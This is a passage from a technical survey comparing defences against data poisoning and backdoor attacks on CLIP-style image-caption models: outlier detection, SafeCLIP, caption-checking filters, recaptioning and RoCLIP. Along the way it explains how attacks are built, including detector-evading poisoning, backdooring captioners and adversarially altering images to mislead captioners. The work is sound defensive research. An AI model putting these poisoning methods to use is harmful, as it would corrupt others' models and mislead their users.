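Detection was worst for the clean-label attack on the transformer, with an AUC of about 71%. That attack succeeded only 19% of the time, so the model may not have learned the patch well enough for the patched images to stand out. But weak attacks aren't always hard to detect. WaNet succeeded only 12% of the time on the same encoder, and its AUC was 96.6%.

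None of the three scores was best in every case. They performed almost equally well against most attacks on the ResNet-50, but on the transformer, plain k-distance did better than SLOF and DAO against five of the ten attacks. Against the blended-picture attack, its false-positive rate was 0.07%, compared with 62.7% for SLOF. A trainer who doesn't know the attack can't choose the score to suit it, so Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 for detection even when the final model has a different encoder.

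Local dimensionality was unreliable as a score on its own. For the patch on the ResNet-50, its AUC was 99.3% at a poison rate of 0.01% but 0.3% at a rate of 1%, because at the higher rate poisoned images had lower local dimensionality than clean ones. Some methods designed for ordinary classifiers also did poorly. One that flags examples with unusually low training loss had AUCs between 28% and 64% on the ResNet-50.

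The researchers repeated the test on two other datasets, again with the ResNet-50. On Conceptual 12M, SLOF's AUC was 99.5% for the patch and 89.7% for the clean-label attack. On RedCaps, they were 93.7% and 89.3%. The clean-label results were clearly lower than on CC3M. The detector's performance on billions of pairs is unknown.

### Higher poison rates and adaptive attackers

The scarcity of poisoned images in a batch can't fully explain why they stand out. At a poison rate of 5%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 100 poisoned images, many more than the 16 neighbours considered, yet the AUC for the patch was still above 99.6% with all three scores. Raising the poison rate did eventually hide the poisoned images, but only at higher rates than would be expected if scarcity were the only cause. The poisoned images were apparently also spread more thinly than clean images are in their own neighbourhoods.

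With 10% of the data poisoned, SLOF's AUC fell to 63%, while k-distance stayed at 95%. This fits the formulas, because SLOF compares a poisoned image only with its neighbours, which may now be poisoned and just as isolated. Raising k to 256 brought both AUCs back to nearly 100%. Few attackers could poison a tenth of a web corpus, but poisoning a tenth of a small specialised dataset is more plausible.

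Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. They added the poisoned images' SLOF score to the training loss to make those images look less isolated. But SLOF's detection AUC rose from 99.86% to 100%. They argue that the attacker would have to hide the images in every possible random batch, which isn't feasible.

This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. The test gives the attacker control over training, which someone who only plants data wouldn't have, but it covers only one way of using that control. It doesn't test an attacker who designs the poisoned images to have close clean neighbours. Even the attack with three triggers and several targets, which wasn't designed to evade the detector, was harder to catch than the plain patch.

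### Retraining on the remaining data

To test whether the detector stops attacks, Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for each of nine attacks. Success rates for the patch, clean-label and targeted poisoning attacks fell from 95–100% to zero, and those for four other attacks fell below 1%. The attack using the Nashville image filter fell from 78.7% to 9.6%, and the attack with three triggers and several targets fell from 74.7% to 15%.

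The clean-label result shows that a filter can stop an attack without catching every poisoned pair. The attacker planted about 1,600 pairs, and the detection figures suggest that deleting 10% of the corpus left roughly 80 to 100 of them, too few for the attack to work. However, this attack needed a relatively large number of poisoned pairs, and a targeted attack can work with far fewer.

ImageNet accuracy, which started at 16% to 17%, changed by at most about one percentage point, partly because many of the deleted pairs were useless. Near the top of the DAO ranking, the researchers found placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the lost photographs. A corpus without such pairs would probably lose more useful data at the same cut-off.

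Deleting 10% is still crude, because for the patch attack it removes about 230,000 pairs to get rid of 230. Deleting 1% was enough for that attack. Huang and colleagues consider 5% sufficient for the other triggers, which seems optimistic because two attacks still had some success after a 10% cut. When the researchers added a second training objective that compares images with images and captions with captions, the success rates of those two attacks fell to 0.3% and 0.2%.

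### Fifteen minutes, after 100 GPU-hours

Huang and colleagues say the detector can clean a dataset the size of CC3M in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. That is one GPU-hour, but it covers only the scoring. Training the first CLIP model takes about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and about 400 on Conceptual 12M.

A trainer who starts from scratch therefore needs two models, a poisoned one to find the suspicious pairs and a clean one to use. The detection model can be smaller than the final one, which would reduce its share of the compute. Scaling the CC3M figure in proportion to the 2.3 billion English pairs of LAION-5B gives roughly 100,000 GPU-hours for the detection model. This extrapolation is probably high, since the CC3M models went through their data 30 times and a trainer with billions of pairs would make fewer passes.

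The trainer could save this cost by looking for outliers in the embeddings of a public CLIP model, but a model that has never seen the attack is unlikely to place a patched street photograph far from other street photographs. Li and colleagues measured how crowded the neighbourhoods of poisoned and clean images were in the embeddings of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. In four of the five attacks they examined, the two distributions were almost identical. In the fifth, MP-Nav, the poisoned images differed mainly because they sat in unusually crowded neighbourhoods, whereas outlier detectors flag images in sparse ones.

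### An accidental backdoor

Huang and colleagues found the birthday cakes in CC3M when they sorted the supposedly clean dataset by DAO score and looked through the top of the list. The 798 similar pictures, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poison rate at which the patch attack worked.

They also illustrate the effect of scoring in batches. Each cake has hundreds of close neighbours in the whole corpus, but a random batch of 2,048 contains an average of 0.7 of them, so the detector treats the cakes as outliers. Deduplication would also have found them, and could have cut them to a single pair before any model was trained.

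To check whether the cakes worked as a trigger, the researchers searched for a pattern that moved the embedding of any image towards the cake caption, penalizing patterns that covered too much of the image. The search found the pattern that worked on 92% of ImageNet test images with their own CC3M model. A second pattern worked on 98.9% with a public OpenCLIP model that someone else had trained on Conceptual 12M.

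Such a search can sometimes find an effective pattern even when there is no backdoor, so the researchers ran a comparison with the caption "a photo of great white shark". Two attempts produced patterns that worked 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison favours the cake search because it started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random pixels. A recognisable cake pasted over a photograph might make even a normal model output "cake". The result makes an accidental backdoor plausible, but starting the shark searches from a photograph of a shark would have been a better control.

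### The same detector in the 2026 comparison

In the 19-attack comparison by Li and colleagues, Huang's detector did far worse. It removed 7.4% of the poison on average, along with 3.8% of the clean pairs. It caught 4.8% of the patched pairs, which is no better than chance, because it also removed 4.95% of the clean pairs in that corpus. It did best against Shadowcast, an attack on models that write text about images, removing 50% of the poison.

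The team reports using official implementations and recommended settings where these existed, but the preprint doesn't give the detector's encoder, score or cut-off. The patch test used a 100,000-pair sample of CC3M, less than a twentieth of the size Huang's group used. The detector deleted close to 5% of the clean pairs on about half of the 19 corpora, but it deleted nothing on three, including the one for targeted poisoning. A rule that deletes a fixed share would have removed some pairs from every corpus, so either the team used some other cut-off or those three runs failed. Zero recall on these three corpora therefore doesn't show that the detector ranked the poison badly.

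The patch result is harder to explain away, because the detector did delete pairs there and they were the wrong ones. Several differences between the studies seem too small to account for it:

- **Cut-off.** On the ResNet-50, a false-positive rate of 0.3% was enough to catch 95% of the patched images. Deleting 5% should have been ample.
- **Encoder.** The transformer gave worse results for the patch, but its AUC was still at least 95% with each of the three scores.
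- **Poison rate.** The 2026 patch corpus had a rate of about 0.5%, and the detector worked at 1% and 5% in Huang's tests.
- **Type of attack.** Many of the 19 attacks don't target CLIP training, which might lower the average. But mean recall on the eight attacks against models that match images with text was only about 4%.

The small corpus may have contributed, since a CLIP model trained on 100,000 pairs has poor embeddings. However, such a model can still learn the trigger. Another filter lowered the patch attack's success rate by 87.5 points, so the attack must have succeeded at least 87.5% of the time without a defence.

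The most likely explanation for the result is that the detector used embeddings from a model that hadn't been trained on the poisoned pairs. Li and colleagues assume a defender who filters before training and has only public encoders, which would probably give recall close to chance. A fault in adapting the method to the new corpora could also explain the result. The description doesn't confirm either explanation. It suggests that the detector used the official code, which would count against the first explanation because the official method trains its own model.

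The success rates after retraining don't help settle the question. For TrojVLM, another attack on text-writing models, the detector removed 4.3% of the poison and reportedly lowered the attack's success by 69.9 points, the same drop TraceGuard achieved by removing all of it. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, success rose by 20 points after filtering. Huang's results remain the better evidence of what the detector can do when it has a model trained on the suspect data. The 2026 results suggest that it can fail completely when another team runs it, and a trainer might not notice, because the detector deletes a normal-looking number of pairs even when it fails.

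### SafeCLIP: learning each modality separately first

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, take a different approach to the problem that the model may learn the attack before the trainer has found the poison. They report that at a poison rate of 0.01%, a single pass of ordinary CLIP training was enough to make the poisoned pairs inseparable from clean ones. Their method, SafeCLIP, delays matching images with captions until it has sorted the pairs:

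1. For five passes through the data, it trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. A portrait of a politician moves towards other portraits, and a caption about bananas towards other captions about fruit.
2. It makes one pass with the normal CLIP loss at a very low learning rate. This links the large groups, such as portraits and captions about people, but is too weak to link one portrait to a caption about bananas.
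3. It computes the cosine similarity of each pair and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve go into a "safe" set and all others into a "risky" set.
4. It trains on the safe set with the CLIP loss, while continuing to train on the images and captions of the risky set separately. After each pass it recalculates the similarities and enlarges the safe set by 1%.

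SafeCLIP is more a training method than a filter, because the risky pairs stay in the corpus. On a million-pair sample of CC3M, its first split counted only 11.4% of the data as safe, and the poison rate in that set was below 0.0004%, down from 0.05%. The split is sensitive to the number of training passes at a low learning rate. With no pass, 12.3% of the poisoned pairs got into the safe set, because images and captions weren't yet linked well enough to compare. One pass reduced this to 0.09%, but with a second pass it was 6.8%.

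The extra compute is modest. The five separate passes and the low-rate pass each take about as long as a normal pass. Fitting the curves happens once and takes about a third as long as a normal pass, and updating the sets makes each later pass about a tenth longer.

Yang and colleagues tried five attacks on the full CC3M dataset and reduced the success of each to nearly zero. Averaged over ten datasets, zero-shot accuracy was 0.9 points higher than without the defence. When Huang and colleagues tried SafeCLIP on CC3M, they also found no loss of accuracy, but several attacks still succeeded. Both groups used a ResNet-50.

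| Attack | Yang and colleagues: no defence | Yang and colleagues: SafeCLIP | Huang and colleagues: no defence | Huang and colleagues: SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clean-label | 58.3% | 0% | 95.0% | 19.9% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 0.3% | 75.9% | 53.6% |
| WaNet | 96% | 0% | 83.8% | 9.4% |

The poison rate doesn't explain the difference, since it was higher in all of Yang's tests. Chance could play a part in the difference for targeted attacks, since the result from Huang's group covers a single image and Yang's covers 16. For the backdoor attacks, Huang's group mostly used template captions, which might be easier to link to the trigger than the training-data captions in Yang's tests, but neither group tested this.

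Yang and colleagues also considered an attack designed to get around SafeCLIP by pairing patched images with accurate captions. After the first sorting, 94.5% of these images were in the risky set, and the attack failed. A random split of the same size would have put nearly 89% of them there, so most of the protection in this case probably came from the later training.

SafeCLIP did much worse in the 2026 comparison. According to Li and colleagues, it raised the success of the patch attack by 75 points and lowered performance on clean tasks by 51. Against targeted poisoning, it lowered the attack's success by 12.5 points and clean performance by 77. The small corpora may partly explain these results. Yang and colleagues had found that the first sorting leaves a smaller and more heavily poisoned safe set with 100,000 pairs than with a million.

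Huang and colleagues report that SafeCLIP is also no longer robust when the poison rate exceeds about 0.5%. This is probably because the poisoned images share a patch, or are copies of one picture, and form a tight group once there are enough of them. Their captions, which all mention the same target, form another. The low-rate pass can then link the two groups just as it links portraits with captions about people. To make tight groups less likely to form, SafeCLIP matches each image with its nearest neighbour from a random pool instead of with an altered copy of itself. Without this measure, 25% of targeted attacks succeeded on two of the smaller datasets.

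The patch corpus in the 2026 comparison was close to the 0.5% limit, which may also explain the failure there. An attacker would need nearly 30 million poisoned pairs to reach the limit in LAION-5B, so it matters mainly for trainers with small corpora.

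## Captions written by a model, as check and as replacement

A captioning model can give the trainer a second caption for every image, one that the attacker didn't write. The trainer can compare it with the scraped caption and delete the pair if the two disagree, or keep the image in the corpus and replace the scraped caption with the new one.

### Comparing two captions

Sieve, a filter published in 2024, makes the comparison directly. A captioning model describes the image, and a text encoder measures how close the description is to the alt-text. If c(x) is the generated caption for image x, y the scraped caption and g the text encoder, the score is

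$$s_{\text{text}}(x,y)=\frac{g(c(x))\cdot g(y)}{\lVert g(c(x))\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

Pairs with low scores go, as with a CLIP-score threshold, but here both vectors come from text.

For the politician's portrait captioned "a ripe banana on a kitchen table", the captioning model might write "a man in a dark suit in front of a flag". The two texts have nothing in common, so the pair gets a low score. For a real photograph of a banana with a patch in the corner, the model would probably write "a banana on a wooden table", which agrees with the scraped caption. A picture of a village festival whose alt-text gives only the festival's local name would also get a low score, because the model would describe a crowd in a street.

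Scoring a caption by its similarity to a model-written one has mostly the same strengths and weaknesses as the CLIP score. However, text printed in an image can raise the CLIP score directly, while it raises this score only if the captioning model copies the words. Li and colleagues cite filters based on generated captions but did not include one in their 19-attack comparison, so their results don't show how much poison Sieve would remove.

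### Asking questions about the image

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, replaced the single description with a series of questions. Their filter, the Versatile Data Cleanser, was designed for images with class labels, such as "airplane", and works in three steps:

1. It collects questions about the label. General ones, such as a request to describe the image briefly, come from templates. For the specific ones, ChatGPT writes questions to which the answer should be yes if the label is right. For "airplane", one such question asks whether the object in the image is designed for flying.
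2. A multimodal language model, which takes both images and text as input, answers each question by looking at the image.
3. The software checks the answers. For the specific questions it searches for the word "yes" or "no", and for the general ones ChatGPT judges whether the answer fits the label.

The score of pair i is the share of its N<sub>q</sub> questions that got the expected answer:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{j=1}^{N_q}\mathbf{1}\{\text{answer } j \text{ is as expected}\}$$

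The filter deletes the pair if s<sub>i</sub> is below a threshold α. Suppose the caption about the banana leads to four questions: whether the picture shows a fruit, whether the main object is yellow, whether it lies on a table, and whether the scene is indoors. An indoor portrait would get one yes, and the patched banana would get four.

Zhu and colleagues tested VDC on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on 100 classes of ImageNet. They used six kinds of backdoor trigger and poisoned about 10% of the images. On average, VDC removed 99.9% of the poisoned images from both datasets, and it wrongly removed 2.75% of the clean images from CIFAR-10 and 1.55% from ImageNet. It needed no clean reference data, whereas several competing methods were given a clean set equal to 4% of the data. In every attack, however, the attacker had put the trigger on an image of something else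 and changed the label to the target, so all the poisoned images were mismatched with their labels. The labels were also single words for things that a model can easily recognise.

Captions are harder to check than labels. They mention moods, places and people's names, which the image may not show. Checking them also takes more compute, because each new caption needs its own questions, while one set of questions about "airplane" can be reused for every image with that label. The multimodal model must then generate N<sub>q</sub> answers per pair, while a CLIP score takes one pass through each encoder.

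### VDC on poisoned captions

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, VDC removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs on average, more than any other filter except their own. But it also removed 23.0% of the clean pairs. The table shows its results on the eight attacks against models that match images with text.

| Attack | Poison recall | Clean false-positive rate | Fall in attack metric after training (points) |
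|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Poison | 99.2% | 10.1% | 19.6 |
| Patch backdoor | 98.4% | 31.0% | 87.5 |
| BadCLIP | 94.9% | 31.0% | 62.9 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.8% | 31.1% | −0.1 |
| BadCLIP++ | 89.7% | 31.0% | 24.0 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 74.7% | 65.5% | 2.6 |
| Targeted poisoning | 32.0% | 31.0% | 0.0 |
| C² Attack | 18.3% | 25.2% | −5.1 |

A filter that deleted pairs at random would have a recall equal to its false-positive rate, so the 98.4% recall for the patch backdoor is a success, while the 32.0% for targeted poisoning is no better than chance. The weak result on targeted poisoning is surprising because the poisoned captions describe something that isn't in the picture, and the CLIP score removed all of them. The filter possibly fails here because a targeted attack uses the same image repeatedly. If the answering model misreads that image, or tends to answer yes about it, the mistake affects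 every poisoned pair. A backdoor spreads its poison over many images, so a few misreadings matter less.

The 65.5% for the Text-Guided Backdoor probably has to do with the corpus. Li and colleagues ran that attack on data for composed retrieval, where the text describes how the picture a user wants should differ from the one shown. Because the text doesn't describe the image itself, questions based on it will often get the wrong answer even when nobody has tampered with the pair.

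VDC removed more of the poison than the CLIP score on average, but it also deleted 23% of the clean pairs, while the CLIP score deleted only 4.6%. The CLIP score removed 36.5% of the poison, and would have removed more with a threshold strict enough to delete 23% of the clean pairs. The strongest evidence for VDC comes from BadCLIP++, where it removed 89.7% of the poison and the CLIP score removed 26.3%. Even there, the attack's success rate fell by only 24 points. The recalls reported for BadCLIP++ are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests that the corpus contained 300 poisoned pairs. If so, the 31 that VDC missed were enough for the attack to succeed most of the time.

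On the other 11 attacks, VDC's recall exceeded 51% only for VL-Trojan, where it reached 86.2%. *Shadowcast* (2024) describes an attack whose texts start from a model's caption of the image. VDC removed 14% of that attack's poisoned pairs and 23.4% of the clean pairs, which is worse than deleting pairs at random.

The false-positive rates are also far higher than those that Zhu and colleagues reported. The move from labels to web captions explains only part of the difference, because VDC also deleted 25.2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images in the C² Attack corpus, about nine times the share in the original tests on that dataset. Li and colleagues may have used a different answering model, different questions or a different threshold. A trainer who adopts VDC should therefore measure how much of a trusted sample it deletes before running it on a whole corpus.

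After VDC removed 31% of the clean data, performance on clean tasks rose by 3.8 points in the patch experiment but fell by 7.8 points in the ToxicTextCLIP experiment and 9.4 points in the BadCLIP++ experiment.

### Replacing the scraped caption

Recaptioning avoids having to decide which pairs are false. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. The trainer downloads the image.
2. An image encoder inside the captioning model turns the picture into a set of vectors.
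3. A language model reads these vectors together with an instruction, such as "Describe the image in twenty words or less", and writes a caption one word at a time.
4. The training software stores the new caption with the image and uses it in place of the alt-text.

Steps 2 and 3 don't use the alt-text, so the attacker's words never reach the model being trained. The portrait stays in the corpus as one more correct example, with a caption about a man in a suit. This only holds if the instruction leaves out the alt-text. Some trainers might include it to help the captioner with names, and then a false caption could influence the new one.

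Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, argue that ordinary mismatched poison fails against such a pipeline because the captioner overwrites the false caption. They infer this from how the pipeline works rather than from an experiment, though the inference is strong for images that the captioner captions correctly. Measuring it would require planting mismatched pairs, recaptioning the corpus, training a model and counting how often the attack succeeds.

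Developers of image generators recaption their data for quality, not security. Wu and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 13 text-to-image models released between October 2022 and October 2024. For three models, it contained no concrete information about the captions. Nine of the other ten used images from the internet, according to their documentation. In its 2023 report on DALL-E 3, OpenAI was the first to state that training on model-written captions significantly improved performance. Every later model in the survey with documented training data was also trained on such captions. Only OpenAI and Google used their own captioners. The other developers used public ones, which an attacker can download.

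Recaptioning also gives some protection against split-view poisoning if the trainer does it after downloading the images. If someone has bought an expired domain and replaced a photograph of an apple with an unrelated picture, the captioner describes the replacement. Captions that a curator writes and publishes with a list of links don't give this protection because, like stored CLIP scores, they are based on the curator's copies.

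### What the attacker still controls

The attacker still chooses the images when a model replaces the captions. In the clean-label backdoor, he adds a patch to real photographs of bananas. The new captions will describe bananas, as the originals did, so the trained model can still learn to link the patch with the word "banana". The attacker can also test his photographs in advance with a public captioner and publish only those whose new captions contain the word.

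Recaptioning should work better against a mismatched backdoor. If the attacker puts the same patch on photographs of dogs, streets and kitchens and captions them all as bananas, recaptioning describes each photograph separately, so the patch no longer appears consistently with any one word. A detailed caption might mention a small checkerboard in the corner, but the model would then associate the patch with the word "checkerboard", which is accurate and doesn't help the attacker.

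An attacker can get his words back into the caption by printing them in the image. If he prints "a ripe banana on a kitchen table" across a portrait of a man in a suit, a captioner that reads lettering may write "a man in a suit with the words 'a ripe banana on a kitchen table'". The new caption contains the false phrase, but it also mentions the man, so it is probably a weaker poison than the original. Instructing the captioner to ignore lettering, or masking the text before captioning, might help, but the captions would also lose book titles and shop names.

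The captioner can also be poisoned, because it was also trained on images and text. Several of the attacks that Li and colleagues reproduced plant backdoors in such models. A captioner with such a backdoor would write the attacker's phrase into the caption of every image that contains the trigger. The attacker could then poison the new corpus by publishing images with the trigger, without writing any false captions.

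### Images that mislead the captioner

The most thoroughly tested way around recaptioning is to alter an image so that a person sees one thing and the captioner describes another. Wu and colleagues call this adversarial mislabeling. In their example, the attacker wants an image generator to produce statues when a user asks for a cat. He takes a photograph of a statue, x<sub>r</sub>, and a photograph of a cat, x<sub>t</sub>, and searches for a small change δ to the statue that solves

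$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\,\phi(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\epsilon$$

where φ is the captioner's image encoder and ε limits the change to any one pixel. Wu and colleagues set ε to 16/255, about 6% of the range from black to full brightness. The altered photograph still looks like a statue, but the language model inside the captioner receives vectors close to those of a cat and describes a cat. An attacker who does this never has to write a caption.

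They tested the method on three public captioners (LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM). They counted an attempt as successful if the caption named the false concept but not the true one, and had a higher CLIP similarity to the false picture than to the original.

| Image collection | LLaVA | BLIP-3 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 73% | 71% | 72% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | 89% | 93% | 91% |

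The researchers suggest that the second collection gave better results because its photographs contain more detail, which makes changes easier to hide. With CogVLM, results barely changed across five captioning instructions, which ranged from a request for as few words as possible to one for the most detailed caption. The basic attack requires a copy of the captioner's encoder, but a modified version without this requirement succeeded over 73% of the time against commercial captioners from Google and Microsoft.

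The researchers then fine-tuned three image generators on 12,500 pairs, in which they poisoned 25 concepts with 125 mislabelled images each. When asked for a poisoned concept, the generators produced something else 94% to 99% of the time, compared with about 9% for an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1. When the researchers instead wrote false captions by hand for unaltered images, the failure rate was 85% to 100%, so misleading the captioner was about as effective as writing the false caption directly.

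These corpora were far more heavily poisoned than any web crawl is likely to be. A quarter of the fine-tuning pairs were poisoned, and the researchers used only images that had already misled the captioner. With 25 images per concept instead of 125, the failure rate was still above 60%. The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch once, on about 500,000 pairs. Poisoned images made up 2.5% of that corpus, with 500 per concept, and the failure rate was 97%. These experiments don't show how many such images an attacker would need among billions.

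It is also unclear how well the attack would work on CLIP. To make a model associate a politician's portrait with bananas, the attacker would publish altered copies that the captioner describes as bananas. The trained model would have to extend that association to the ordinary portrait, but it might instead link only the alteration to bananas. If its image encoder resembles the captioner's, it may also represent the altered copies as bananas from the start. The caption would then already match the image, and the model would learn little about the politician's face from the pair.

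The trainer can try to destroy the alterations before captioning. Wu and colleagues report that simple image transformations disrupt most of them, but that an attacker can make the alterations robust to basic transformations. DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean each image, worked better, but the cleaned images got worse captions. The trainer could keep the original image for training and use the cleaned one only for captioning, as T-MARS does with its masked images. The captions would still be worse, and the trainer would still have to run a generator on every image.

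### Mixing scraped and generated captions

A captioning model can only describe what is visible in the image or what it learned in its own training. It may describe a little-known politician as "a man in a suit" and a local festival as "people dancing in a street", and a model trained only on such captions would never learn either name. Captions from one model with one instruction also tend to be similar in length and phrasing. To keep names and variety, a trainer can use both the original and the generated caption, choosing one at random each time an image comes up in training.

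Suppose the corpus contains 300 mismatched poisoned pairs, and the software uses the scraped caption with probability q. In one pass through the data, the model trains on an average of 300q poisoned images with their false captions, which is 150, give or take about 17, when q is one half. The table compares this with 300 patched photographs of bananas, assuming the captioner recognises the banana every time.

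| Share of scraped captions | False captions per pass, mismatched poison | Captions naming the banana per pass, patched photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 300 |
| 50% | 150 | 300 |
| 10% | 30 | 300 |
| 0% | 0 | 300 |

An attacker who knows q can make up for the loss by planting 1/q times as many pairs. If q is one half, a targeted attack that works with three pairs would need about six, which takes almost no extra effort.

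Mixing does somewhat more than halve the poison, however, because in the other half of the cases the model trains on the same portrait with a true caption, which pulls its embedding back towards other portraits. An experiment would be needed to measure how much this helps, since the true and false captions may not have equal effects.

The timing of the choice also matters. If the software picks a caption again on every pass through the data, 30 passes will almost certainly include all 300 false captions, which preserves the variety that targeted poisoning relies on. If it picks one caption per image before training and deletes the other, about 150 of the false captions disappear. A trainer worried about poison should prefer the second method, although it also discards the scraped names for half of the images.

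A third option is to keep the scraped caption where it agrees with the generated one and use the generated caption elsewhere. This would remove most mismatched poison without losing any images. But captions with details the captioner couldn't have supplied, such as the festival's name, are the most likely to fail the check.

### What recaptioning costs

A captioner writes its text word by word, so it takes far more computation per image than a CLIP encoder. Its speed depends on the model, the hardware and the length of the captions. At an assumed 10 images per second on one GPU, captioning the 3 million images of CC3M would take about 83 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the roughly 100 GPU-hours Carlini and Terzis needed to train a CLIP model on them. The 2.3 billion English pairs of LAION-5B would take about 64,000 GPU-hours at the same speed.

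The trainer needs to caption a corpus only once and can use the captions for any number of models. Speed still affects the choice of captioner. Wu and colleagues used LLaVA for their one model trained from scratch because it was the fastest of the three. Recaptioning only the pairs that fail a faster filter would avoid most of the computation, but it would keep the false captions that the filter missed.

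### Borrowing a caption from another image

RoCLIP replaces captions without a captioner. During training, it gives an image whichever caption from a pool of other captions fits it best. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, developed it a year before SafeCLIP, and like SafeCLIP it is a training method that deletes nothing. It works as follows:

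1. The software keeps a pool of randomly chosen captions, equal in number to 2% of the corpus. After each batch, the batch's captions enter the pool and the oldest leave.
2. It alters every image and caption slightly. It crops, flips, blurs or recolours the images, and it swaps, deletes or replaces words in the captions.
3. In every third pass through the data, it ignores each image's own caption and finds the caption in the pool whose embedding is nearest to the image's. The CLIP loss then treats that caption as the correct one.
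4. In the other passes, it trains on the original pairs in the usual way.

If z<sub>j</sub> is the embedding of image j and the u<sub>p</sub> are the embeddings in the pool P, step 3 chooses

$$\mathrm{nn}(j)=\arg\min_{p\in P}\lVert z_j-u_p\rVert_2$$

The method relies on the order in which a model learns. Thousands of dog photographs with captions about dogs push the encoders in the same direction, so the photographs and captions soon move closer together. A portrait with a caption about bananas has no such support from other pairs, so early in training it is closer to captions about people, and step 3 reinforces that connection. In one test, the researchers paired 15 pictures of a deer with captions about trucks. The method matched most clean images with a pool caption from the right category, and it matched the deer pictures with captions about things other than trucks.

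When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a million pairs from CC3M, RoCLIP reduced the success of targeted poisoning from 15 of 16 images to 2 (93.75% to 12.5%). It reduced the success of a patch backdoor with 150 poisoned pairs from 78% to zero. When 1% of the corpus was poisoned, targeted poisoning still succeeded only 12.5% of the time, with matching in every second pass instead of every third.

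The pool doesn't account for all of the method's benefit. The researchers tested the method's two parts separately on a smaller corpus of 100,000 pairs. The last column shows results for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's image embeddings with labelled examples.

| Method | Targeted poisoning | Patch backdoor | Linear probe on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP training | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
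| Altered images and captions only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Altering the images was enough to stop the patch backdoor, perhaps because the patch was always in the same corner and cropping often removes it. These alterations probably also explain why RoCLIP stopped an attack that puts the patch only on images whose captions fit the target, since matching a patched banana with another image's caption about a banana would still pair the patch with the word.

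The table also shows that the pool lowered the linear-probe result by 2 points compared with ordinary training, and by nearly 6 points compared with altered images and captions alone. Zero-shot accuracy on the million-pair corpus also fell, from 10.4% to 9.3% on average over ten datasets, and from 9.6% to 6.6% on ImageNet, almost a third lower. Yang and colleagues describe this as similar to ordinary CLIP, which understates the drop. A borrowed caption may fit an image in general but get the breed of dog or the name of the person wrong, and zero-shot classification depends on such details.

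Li and colleagues found larger losses. The table gives RoCLIP's effect compared with undefended training.

| Attack | Fall in attack metric (points) | Change in clean performance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicTextCLIP | 92.9 | −17.8 |
| BadCLIP++ | 85.4 | −5.2 |
| MM-Poison | 20.8 | −59.0 |
| Patch backdoor | 15.4 | −14.9 |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.0 | −13.0 |
| BadCLIP | 0.0 | +25.5 |

RoCLIP stopped ToxicTextCLIP almost completely, although the attack had survived filters that removed more than 90% of its poison. RoCLIP weakens the link between every image and its caption, so it doesn't have to find the poisoned pairs. But it did nothing against targeted poisoning, one of the two attacks Yang and colleagues designed it to stop. Five of the six corpora, including the one for targeted poisoning, were samples of 100,000 CC3M pairs. Their small size can't fully explain the failure, because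 RoCLIP stopped targeted poisoning on a sample of that size in the original tests. The 25.5-point gain for BadCLIP is hard to attribute to the defence and may reflect an undefended run that went badly.

In the original experiments, RoCLIP made each pass about 6% longer, mostly because of the altered images. That figure would not hold for billions of pairs if the pool stayed at 2% of the corpus. For the English part of LAION-5B, the pool would contain 46 million captions, and each matching pass would take about 10<sup>17</sup> comparisons. A smaller pool would need fewer comparisons. A pool of 0.2% protected the 100,000-pair model equally well, but accuracy fell further because fewer images were matched with a suitable caption.

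### Matching regions with words

An image's single embedding mostly reflects its main subject, so a caption can look like a good match even if it gets the rest of the picture wrong. OTCCLIP tries to find better captions by comparing parts of the image with individual words. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, keep a vector for each region of the image and each token of the caption, a token being a word or part of one. They then calculate how cheaply the regions can be assigned to the tokens:

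$$M=\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,C_{uv},\qquad C_{uv}=1-\text{similarity of region }u\text{ and token }v$$

T<sub>uv</sub> is the share of region u's weight that goes to token v. All of each region's weight must be assigned, and each token must receive a fixed total. In practice, the software adds a smoothing term that makes the minimum faster to find.

Suppose an image has two regions, a dog and some sand, each with half the weight. If the distance is 0.1 between a matching region and word and 0.9 between any others (invented numbers), the caption "dog, sand" has a total distance of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. The caption "dog, table" has a total distance of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, because no region matches "table". The software picks the caption with the smallest total distance from a pool of 10,000. It also adds terms to the training loss that bring matching regions and words closer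 together.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on a million pairs from CC3M. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.8% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Patch | 93.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch on images that fit the target | 71.0% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended picture | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
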